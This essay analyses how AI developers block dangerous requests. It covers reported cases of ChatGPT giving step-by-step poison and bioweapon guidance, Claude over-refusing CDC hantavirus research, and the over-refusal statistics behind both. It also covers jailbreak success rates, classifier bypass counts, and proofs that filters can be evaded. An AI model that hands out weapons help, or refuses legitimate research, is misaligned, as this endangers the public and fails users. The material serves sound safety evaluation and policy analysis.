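A reputation for few restrictions can attract customers. When xAI introduced its chatbot Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Such a brand makes visible refusals more embarrassing, but Grok's good test results in biology suggest that a company can welcome rude jokes and political controversy and still block weapons requests.

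### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into how OpenAI had weighed these downsides in biology. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026).

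By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had reportedly shown that prolonged questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. The next year, employees predicted that the model might soon give meaningful help to someone with limited training in biology. According to Digital Trends, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it treated the model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, a published policy that matches safeguards to capabilities. The company added protections but said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could enable a novice to cause severe harm.

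Hundreds of users then asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most asked about poisons. Some users received step-by-step instructions that, according to employees, a high school biology student could follow. Experts on biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of them "deadly accurate", in the Journal's words.

OpenAI banned the users but did not report any of them to the authorities. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that the law did not require it to. The company says it does refer cases that pose a credible real-world danger. It had also banned Van Rootselaar's first account that June without reporting it to the authorities.

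OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse requests too often. They were reluctant to have ChatGPT turn down large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on it. Employees kept finding troubling answers after GPT-5's release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. The later GPT-5.6 models are rated "High" again.

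The executives' reason is serious, but it also suits the company's commercial interests, because drug researchers are paying customers. A company would have given staff the same instruction whether it wanted to protect medical research or its sales. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI looked for ways to serve researchers without answering everyone, such as special access for vetted laboratories, and how soon it did so.

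The investigation doesn't support the claim that OpenAI made no effort, since the company detected the conversations and banned the users. It could support a charge of weak effort, depending on whether the users had to get around a refusal. Pearl points out that the Journal doesn't fully explain what the detected conversations involved.

The Journal also reported a case in which Anthropic blocked too much. During an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen. Anthropic risked losing some goodwill and perhaps a customer, while any delay in the response to the outbreak would have harmed the public. The company therefore bears only part of the harm from blocking too much, as it does from blocking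 too little. A company that fears headlines about weapons more than complaints from scientists may well block more than it should.

Stricter refusals did not make Claude immune to attack either. Researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, told the Journal that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini within five exchanges. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88%.

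### Where the incentive should be strong or weak

If companies respond to costs as the model assumes, they should put most effort into preventing harms that victims can trace to them, that journalists write about or that governments regulate. They should put less into areas where blocking requests loses them a lot of revenue.

Biology and cybersecurity fit that prediction fairly well. Gleave says that companies can keep a wide safety margin in biology but not in cybersecurity, because coding agents bring in much of the revenue. He also gives a technical reason, that malicious system software closely resembles ordinary system software. Either reason alone could produce weaker cybersecurity safeguards, so the gap between the two fields doesn't prove that a company put money first. Anthropic also blocks exploit development on Fable 5, although security professionals would pay for it.

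Financial incentives alone don't easily explain why biology safeguards are strong. A catastrophic pandemic would cost far more than any company is worth, so fear of lawsuits should do little to prevent one. Companies nevertheless started with biology. Gleave attributes this to their voluntary commitments, which concentrated on biology, and to the clearer line experts have drawn there between safe and dangerous questions. Government attention and staff members' convictions probably contributed. Revenue can't fully explain the focus on biology, because blocking requests about chemical weapons or explosives shouldn't cost much revenue either, yet some companies protect those areas much less well.

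In a lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's published rules for its models treat the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit that users can't override, while its guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build such a limit and chose not to build one for medication.

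This is what the model would predict. A publisher can identify its own text in an answer and has lawyers ready to sue. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs in the violence cases, lists a $1.5 billion settlement in a copyright class action against an AI company. A patient's family, by contrast, may never learn what a chatbot told her. But a rule against copying text is also easier to write than a rule against harmful medical advice, and more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Those users would lose a lot if the company banned the whole subject. OpenAI calls the death heartbreaking and says it has since withdrawn the AI model Wan used. No court has ruled on the claims.

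Outside pressure does not fully explain how developers respond to safety problems. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, one developer treats it as a top priority while another replies that it is "not on our roadmap". He doesn't name the developers. Both presumably face similar courts and regulators, so the difference must come from something within the companies, such as what they sell, how much they expect a scandal to hurt them, or how much their managers care.

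### Whether a safeguard matters if others will answer

A company could argue that its safeguards achieve nothing because an attacker it refuses can ask another model, and this is partly right. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break the safeguards of a leading open-weight model, while breaking those of the best hosted models can take an expert weeks. He expects that if every US developer adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

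Some users have already automated switching to another AI model when one blocks their request. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more transmissible. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the researchers had used an outside platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another model.

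But the same case also provides evidence against the argument. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude through other services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. They would have had little reason to do so if the substitute had been just as good. They may only have wanted Claude for convenience or for harmless work, and the account comes from Anthropic, which benefits if its model seems hard to replace. Still, a refusal does some good if it leaves an attacker with a worse tool.

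A safeguard can be worthwhile for society even if much of the harm it blocks happens anyway through other models. Suppose again that a $20 million safeguard stops $100 million of harm through the company's own model. If 60% of that harm happens through other models instead, society still avoids $40 million of harm, twice the safeguard's cost. The cost exceeds the benefit to society only when more than 80% of the harm moves elsewhere.

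A company has nearly the same incentive to block dangerous requests even if attackers can turn to another model, because victims sue the maker of the chatbot the attacker used and newspapers name that company in their headlines. If the company would bear 30% of $100 million in harm done through its model, the safeguard saves it $30 million even if every attacker succeeds elsewhere. So a company that says "others will answer" may have a point that blocking does less for the public, but it hasn't shown that it lacks a reason to block.

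Anthropic used a version of the argument when it defended Fable 5 by pointing to other models that could do the same. The point is fair as a measure of how much danger one bypass adds, but a competitor with weaker safeguards could use it to defend its own failures. If every company accepted it as a reason not to block dangerous requests, each could point to the others and none would have to block them.

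The argument is weakest for the most capable model on the market, because for a while no equal substitute exists. Pearl guesses that an uncensored model might match the abilities of today's leading models in about two years. A delay that long helps defenders. Gleave notes that hospitals can take more than a year to install security fixes, so two years could let them finish before they face a new kind of attack.

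## What even a full effort cannot block

A company that wants to block every dangerous request has to block many harmless ones too. Dangerous and harmless requests can look identical, dangerous ones are very rare, attackers change their methods, and computer scientists have proved that some kinds of perfect filter can't exist. Each of these difficulties is a valid excuse for some failures but not others.

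### The same words from a researcher and an attacker

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask, in the same words, how to keep a virus stable in storage. They differ in what they intend to do with the answer, which the text doesn't show. Even a better classifier can't identify their intent from the text, so a company that judges only the text has to answer both or refuse both.

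The company can look beyond the text, for example by checking who the user is. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued early on for this approach, proposing that companies treat dangerous requests as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. It also pointed out that someone can combine several individually harmless answers into something harmful. A filter that examines one answer at a time will miss this, however accurate it is.

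Most requests are unambiguous, though. The rules behind Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier permit explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The hard cases lie between these groups, and the classifier makes more of its mistakes there. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

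Scale AI's *Fortress* tests safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, and it measures both kinds of error. It pairs each of 500 hostile prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Each model gets a risk score from 0 to 100 for how much usable harmful information it gives, and an over-refusal score, which is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses.

Two models that refuse harmless prompts at almost the same rate can differ greatly in risk. Claude 4 Opus refused 1.9% of harmless prompts and had a risk score of 25, while a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.6% and scored 62. Ambiguity can't account for most of that gap, because both models were given the same prompts. At the extremes, the results do look like a trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of only 13 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while the Chinese model DeepSeek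 R1 refused 0.5% and scored 74. All four models are now old, and other AI models did the scoring, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's products. They do show that a company can lower its risk without refusing many more harmless requests.

Dual-use information has both legitimate and harmful uses, so a company can be excused for some wrong decisions about borderline requests. This is a weak excuse for a successful jailbreak, because if a model refuses a plain request and then answers the same request in disguise, the company had already decided that the content was too dangerous to give out.

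### A few dangerous messages among a billion

Suppose users send a chatbot a billion messages, of which 10,000 are dangerous. A classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but a classifier this accurate would be very good.

Suppose a filter screens a billion messages, 10,000 of which are dangerous. It catches 9,900 of the dangerous messages and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990,000 harmless messages, or 999,990 of them. Only about 1 in 100 of its roughly 1,010,000 flags is correct.

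The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (d × c) ÷ (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

Here d is the share of messages that are dangerous, c is the share of those the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags. Because d is so small, f affects how often a flag is correct far more than c does. Even if the classifier caught every dangerous message, only about 1 in 100 of the messages it flagged would be dangerous. Cutting f tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise that to about 9 in 100.

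The company could ask people to check the flags, but at one minute each this would take almost 17,000 hours. A more practical option is to have a second, more careful classifier check only the messages that the first one flags. If the second classifier confirmed 99% of the dangerous messages it received and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, the number of harmless messages blocked would fall from about a million to about 10,000. Roughly half of all blocks would then be correct.

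That result depends on the two classifiers making unrelated mistakes. But the harmless messages that reach the second classifier are the ones that look dangerous, so it will probably misjudge a larger share of them than of harmless messages in general. The table includes a case in which it wrongly confirms 10% of them as dangerous.

| Invented design | Dangerous messages blocked | Dangerous messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
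|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9,900 | 100 | 999,990 | 1% |
| Second stage with unrelated mistakes | 9,801 | 199 | 10,000 | 49% |
| Second stage with related mistakes | 9,801 | 199 | 99,999 | 9% |
| Looser first stage, then a second stage | 9,890 | 110 | 499,995 | 2% |

A second stage also lets some dangerous messages through, because the system blocks a message only if both classifiers flag it. The company can make up for this by setting the first classifier to flag more messages. In the last row, the first classifier catches 99.9% of dangerous messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the second again wrongly confirms 1% of those harmless ones. This design misses only slightly more dangerous messages than the single classifier and blocks half as many harmless ones.

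Anthropic's newest published design resembles that last row. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its first stage sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That is 500,000 refusals per billion messages. If only 10,000 of those billion messages were dangerous, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. An average user would still see a refusal only once in 2,000 messages, though a chemist would probably see one more often.

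A company can also reduce the harm from each false alarm. Anthropic passes blocked biology requests from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5, so a student whom the classifier wrongly flags gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This lets the company flag more messages.

Because dangerous messages are rare, a sensible company lets some through. Suppose the company could raise the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% only by wrongly flagging 1% of harmless messages instead of 0.1%. It would stop 90 more dangerous messages and block about 9 million more harmless ones, or 100,000 for each dangerous message stopped. That might be worthwhile to prevent help with a pandemic virus, but hardly to prevent help with shoplifting. Rarity is a much weaker excuse when a model answers a plain request for a nerve agent recipe. Very few harmless messages look like that, so the company could block it without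 many false alarms.

### Attackers adapt and may need only one success

A developer measures a classifier's catch rate against a particular set of attacks. Real attackers notice what fails and try something else. If each attempt has a probability p of working, the probability that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that nobody intervenes. A company can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts after repeated blocks, at least until the attacker opens new ones.

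Safeguards can also fail on inputs their developers didn't expect, even when nobody is attacking them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Google found that the probes were effective and needed little compute, but those trained on short texts performed badly on long ones.

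Still, one success is often not enough, because making a weapon takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* models this with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful tester in Anthropic's trial. If an attacker needed a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, though a universal jailbreak removes this protection.

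A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using very difficult science questions. The model answered 74% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32% with the other. An attacker who can't check the answers may not notice the errors. But as Anthropic points out, the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage.

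Companies can adapt too, by training their classifiers on a bypass once it is public and looking for variants of it. The fact that attackers adapt is therefore a much better excuse for failing to block a new bypass than an old one.

### What the mathematical results prove

Several theoretical papers prove that certain kinds of safeguards must be imperfect. All of them rely on assumptions that determine how much we can infer from the results about a real company.

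*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows, within its mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, and longer prompts can make it more likely. If refusal training makes dangerous answers rarer without eliminating them, some prompt can therefore still produce them. The proof doesn't establish how hard that prompt would be to find, and it concerns the model alone, without a separate classifier.

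Glukhov and colleagues studied filters that classify text by its meaning. They used Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way. No filter could therefore correctly classify every piece of code a model might write. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

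They then proved that, for texts of limited length, a consistent filter would have to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that a model can re-encode its answer in any way the user asks, and that the filter can't determine which encodings the user can reverse, so any answer might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. But real models carry out such instructions imperfectly, and the proof covers only filters on answers, not on requests.

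*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes more exactly when a perfect filter is possible. It assumes that a model can produce every finite string of text. Under that assumption, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would cause harm when run is not, and any filter for it will misjudge infinitely many outputs.

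The theorem sets no minimum error rate, because infinitely many possible mistakes may make up a tiny share of what users actually see. It also doesn't apply to a model that limits the length of its answers. A perfect filter exists in principle for that model, although perhaps nobody knows how to build it. Amer and colleagues write that "none of this shows that guardrails are ineffective".

They also warn that a low average error rate doesn't guarantee safety against attackers. The expected loss per message is at least:

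α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the message comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that answer causes. In the earlier example, α is 1 in 100,000 and σ is 1%. If each success causes at least $1 million of harm, the expected loss is at least 10 cents per message, or $100 million for a billion messages, even though the classifier judges 99.9% of all messages correctly. A regulator should therefore ask how often determined attackers succeed, as well as how accurate the filter is overall. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerated error rate for a particular kind of use and attacker, since nobody can meet a rule that demands perfection.

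The best-known result concerns the cost of filtering. A company normally wants a filter that is much cheaper to run than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this difference can be a weakness. They used time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computing. One version requires the solver to calculate:

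r^(2^t) mod n

The number n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square the number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. If t is large enough, a model has time to solve the puzzle but a faster, weaker filter does not.

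Ball and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The model in their proof is one they designed to find and solve time-lock puzzles, and they concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". They did not prove that ChatGPT or Claude has this weakness. Their result also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter lacks full access to the model's internal workings.

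They proved a similar result for filters on answers, including filters more powerful than the model. It applies when harm is difficult to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter on answers is easy to build. Instructions for making a nerve agent are presumably much easier to recognise as harmful than that business plan.

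The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the proof, but the article also gives a reason to take the theory seriously. Researchers inspired by the work used a much simpler technique to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and it exploited the same difference in power between filter and model. Ball and colleagues add that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers used such a weakness to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

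A company can fairly cite these results when a critic demands perfect safeguards, but not to excuse a particular bypass, because none of them shows that the bypass had to stay open. The result on low-compute filters suggests improving them by letting them use the model's internal activity. Google and Anthropic have both built filters that do this.

### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how much a serious effort can achieve. The figures below are all the company's own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, but reviewers don't normally repeat a company's tests.

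For the original 2025 design, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got all ten answers. Nobody found one, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine submissions got at least seven answers, so a looser definition might have counted some of them as universal.

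The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 AI-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

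Anthropic next opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, and reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. The classifiers held for five days. Then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

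*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, addressed weaknesses in an earlier design that judged requests and answers separately. Some attacks had worked because neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous without the other. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This helped, but it took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic therefore put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and later replaced that first classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no compute because the model produces this activity anyway. It also tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier, which makes the two useful in combination.

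Anthropic ran a similar attack programme against each version. Anthropic rated a bypass high-risk if the bypass produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk bypasses found | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
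| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1,700 hours of testing on the final version of its system. The only high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find, and no bypass produced answers to all eight questions. The paper estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4.

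The drop in cost is more certain than the gain in security. If the final version had been no stronger than the earlier design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk bypasses in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. Expert attackers it turned to outside its usual programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

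Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 sample. But the earlier design in the table refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate was about a third. In the last step, refusals rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.05%, while the cost fell eightfold.

These results cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless requests overlap more. When Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier for the relaunch of Fable 5, it said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A regulator can reasonably expect other large developers to match Anthropic's results on these weapons, but should be more cautious about expecting the same in other areas.

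### Which failures difficulty explains

The difficulty of blocking dangerous requests is enough to explain why testers at the UK AI Security Institute could find some bypass in every system, but not why an old, simple bypass works at only one company. If competitors block that bypass without refusing many more harmless requests, the rarity of dangerous requests isn't the obstacle. Nor are the mathematical limits, since they apply to those competitors too.

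The comparison has to include over-refusal. Anthropic's prototype resisted attack very well, but other companies would have been right not to copy it, because it refused 44% of its traffic. A competitor's success is not good evidence if it depended on refusing this many requests.

Cost is a weak defence for a large developer if strong classifiers add only about 1% to computing. A small firm has a better case because it may not have the specialists to build and retrain classifiers, and Anthropic left some details out of its 2025 paper for security reasons. A firm that builds its product on another company's model usually can't read the model's internal activity, so it can't add a probe. It can still put a separate filter around the model and choose a supplier whose safeguards already block the old bypass.

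## Reading a company's own account of its safeguards

Most of what outsiders know about a company's safeguards comes from the company itself. Some of its documents commit it to doing something, while others only describe what it has done.

### What each kind of document commits a company to

A usage policy mainly binds customers. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, has an acceptable use policy for its Grok models, but such a policy doesn't mean a company has trained its model to refuse or would notice a breach. The policy is still the first document to check when deciding whether a dangerous answer reflects a failure or permissive rules, because it lists what the company forbids.

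A bounty page commits the company to paying for certain reports of weaknesses, so the list of what qualifies matters most. Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI developers. When Fire and colleagues contacted companies about their jailbreak, some said that jailbreaks didn't qualify.

A spokesperson's reply usually doesn't commit the company to anything. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the model had undergone "pre-release testing". Every large developer tests its models before release, so the reply didn't help anyone judge the safeguards.

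AI companies make their most important promises in their safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 include a policy on updating the framework, so any promise in them may change.

Frameworks often leave open who decides and by what standard. Under its current framework, xAI (2026) will release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", but the rule contains no number and xAI itself makes the judgment. xAI also writes that it "may" use public and internal tests to measure resistance to weapons requests and "may" shut down a system during an emergency, which commits it to neither. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps at other companies. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind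 could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

System cards provide better evidence because they report what the company did for a particular model, but companies sometimes publish them late. xAI launched Grok 4 without one, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, and the card it later published is dated August, the month after the launch. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, six days before the date on its card.

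Companies also revise their cards, so a careful reader saves a dated copy. Five days after the date on the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected its results on four tests, including one on cyberattacks and one on self-harm. Six days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI revised it to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as intended. OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Both companies listed the changes at the top of the card, which is good practice.

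### How the leading developers' accounts compare

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all describe roughly the same layers of protection: refusal training, classifiers, and some form of action against users who misuse the model, so listing the layers does little to distinguish the companies. The table compares more informative details.

| Company and system | Dangers covered | Result the company reports for attacks | Limit or failure the company reports |
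|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity | The model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests | Some universal jailbreaks probably exist |
| Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One high-risk bypass in 198,000 attempts | Full resistance is "probably impossible" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon | The same weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, risks from automated AI research | Red-team results met the thresholds for launch | Without safeguards, the model may be approaching dangerous capability levels in biology and cybersecurity |
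| xAI, Grok 4.5 | The same weapons, cybersecurity, child safety, self-harm | The model complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack | The model complied with 7.8% of harmful or dual-use requests in a cyber test |

These results are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused only 59% of requests in the cyber tests that Astra passed 91.5% of the time. Sol therefore failed 41% of the time on OpenAI's tests, while Grok 4.5 failed 0.73% of the time on xAI's. Those two numbers alone would favor Grok, but when FAR.AI attacked both models in the same way, it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Sol.

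OpenAI presents its percentage as a measure of how well the model itself refuses, whereas FAR.AI also had to get past the classifiers around the model. Each company also chose its own attacks, and a company that chose harder ones will report a worse result. Ranking companies by their own numbers would therefore favor those that chose easier attacks.

The companies differ more clearly in how they use outside testers. OpenAI had four private firms attack Astra, and Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) names no outside tester of the model's safeguards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) thanks 14 testing partners, but most of them measured coding, engineering or office work. It credits only one, Scale AI, with a safeguard test, which covered radiological and nuclear requests.

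Anthropic and xAI both publish figures on wrongful refusals, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of real traffic, while Grok 4.5 refused no more than 1.1% of the harmless tasks in xAI's cyber test. A company's results are incomplete if it reports how many attacks it blocks but not how many legitimate requests it refuses.

Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai both fall short of this in what they publish. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a fuller safety framework than before, but asks it to set measurable thresholds and arrange audits. Z.ai has no published framework. The institute says Z.ai is more open than other Chinese developers and has built some safety research into its products, but largely defers to government rules. This makes it hard to tell whether Z.ai has tested its safeguards well, badly or not at all.

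### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind published one of the longest accounts, a 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model, alongside a 14-page model card. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents on his blog thezvi, welcomed the length but found the report frustrating and often came across scores he had no way to interpret.

The report names many kinds of safeguard, including classifiers, probes that read the model's internal activity, fixed rules that search for suspicious text, and monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After launch, Google also looks for signs of deliberate misuse and acts against accounts. Mowshowitz wanted more detail, but says Google keeps this part vague to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also withheld details of its classifiers in 2025, for security reasons. Either reason can justify hiding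 how a filter works, but a company could usually still publish how often the filter fails.

Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz accuses Google of choosing whichever comparison made Argon look better, most clearly in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If he is right, a reader can't tell where Argon is worse than an earlier model. Google could have avoided the suspicion by reporting results for both older models on every test.

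Some of the wording is also too vague to check. Google says Argon resisted prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, "in most test scenarios". That could mean 51% or 99%. Google adds in the model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is informative only to someone who knows the thresholds.

Google runs many tests for dangerous capabilities and then makes an overall judgement. Mowshowitz writes that this approach works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. Because the approach depends on the company's culture, an outsider can't use the resulting assessment as evidence of that culture. Mowshowitz considers the three leading companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but says none of them is willing to commit to anything.

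The report is still good evidence that Google has made a real effort. A company that had done nothing would struggle to describe so many specific safeguards, and an auditor could ask to see each one. The report is much weaker evidence that those safeguards match the best available.

### Signs of an empty account

Companies often mention "layers" of protection. In its 2026 update on responsible AI, Google describes safety filters and special instructions to the model as "additional layers of protection". That phrase would be true whether a filter caught 20% of dangerous requests or 99%. Suppose a product has three layers, each of which misses half of all attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, one attack in eight gets through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three miss the same attacks, half get through. A reader can learn very little from the number of layers without failure rates, preferably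 including one for the whole system.

A layer of a safety strategy may not be a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute credits the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud with a "two-layered safety strategy", but the layers it lists are two teams of employees.

Another warning sign is a company that compares a model only with its own older models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says companies usually described their safeguards this way before the leaderboard existed. OpenAI says that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", and its cyber tests support that claim, with the failure rate falling from 41% to 8.5%. Such comparisons help show whether a company is still working on the problem. But a company that cut its failure rate from 80% to 40% could also claim a large improvement while its competitors were at 5%.

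Some accounts present results on plain requests as if they measured resistance to attack. The Grok 4.5 card reports that the model correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests with all its safeguards on. This is evidence that xAI made some safety effort. But the description of the test doesn't mention jailbreaks, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the safeguards work when someone tries to get around them. xAI rightly lists its jailbreak test separately, and a press release that called the 97.9% figure "robustness" would be misleading.

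Finally, a company may report results only without safeguards or only with them. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* explains that readers need both, because results without safeguards measure what an attacker could get after a bypass, while results with safeguards measure how hard the bypass is. A model that gives no dangerous help may lack the necessary knowledge, in which case its safeguards have not been seriously tested.

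FAR.AI demonstrated the difference on older models. OpenAI's o1 answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. When FAR.AI turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, both models complied less than 15% of the time. They looked equally safe by that measure, but bypassing o1's safeguards would have given an attacker much more knowledge. GPT-4o scored about as well as o1 on the questions and complied with half of the requests.

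SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also illustrates the problem. Its first version compared how well models could reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Grok scored 80.4% with its safeguards off, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0% because it refused every task. A footnote explained the zero, but the chart still compared one model's ability with another's refusals. A later revision used other companies' results without safeguards where possible. Opus 4.8 rose to 78.1%, and Grok fell from first place to third.

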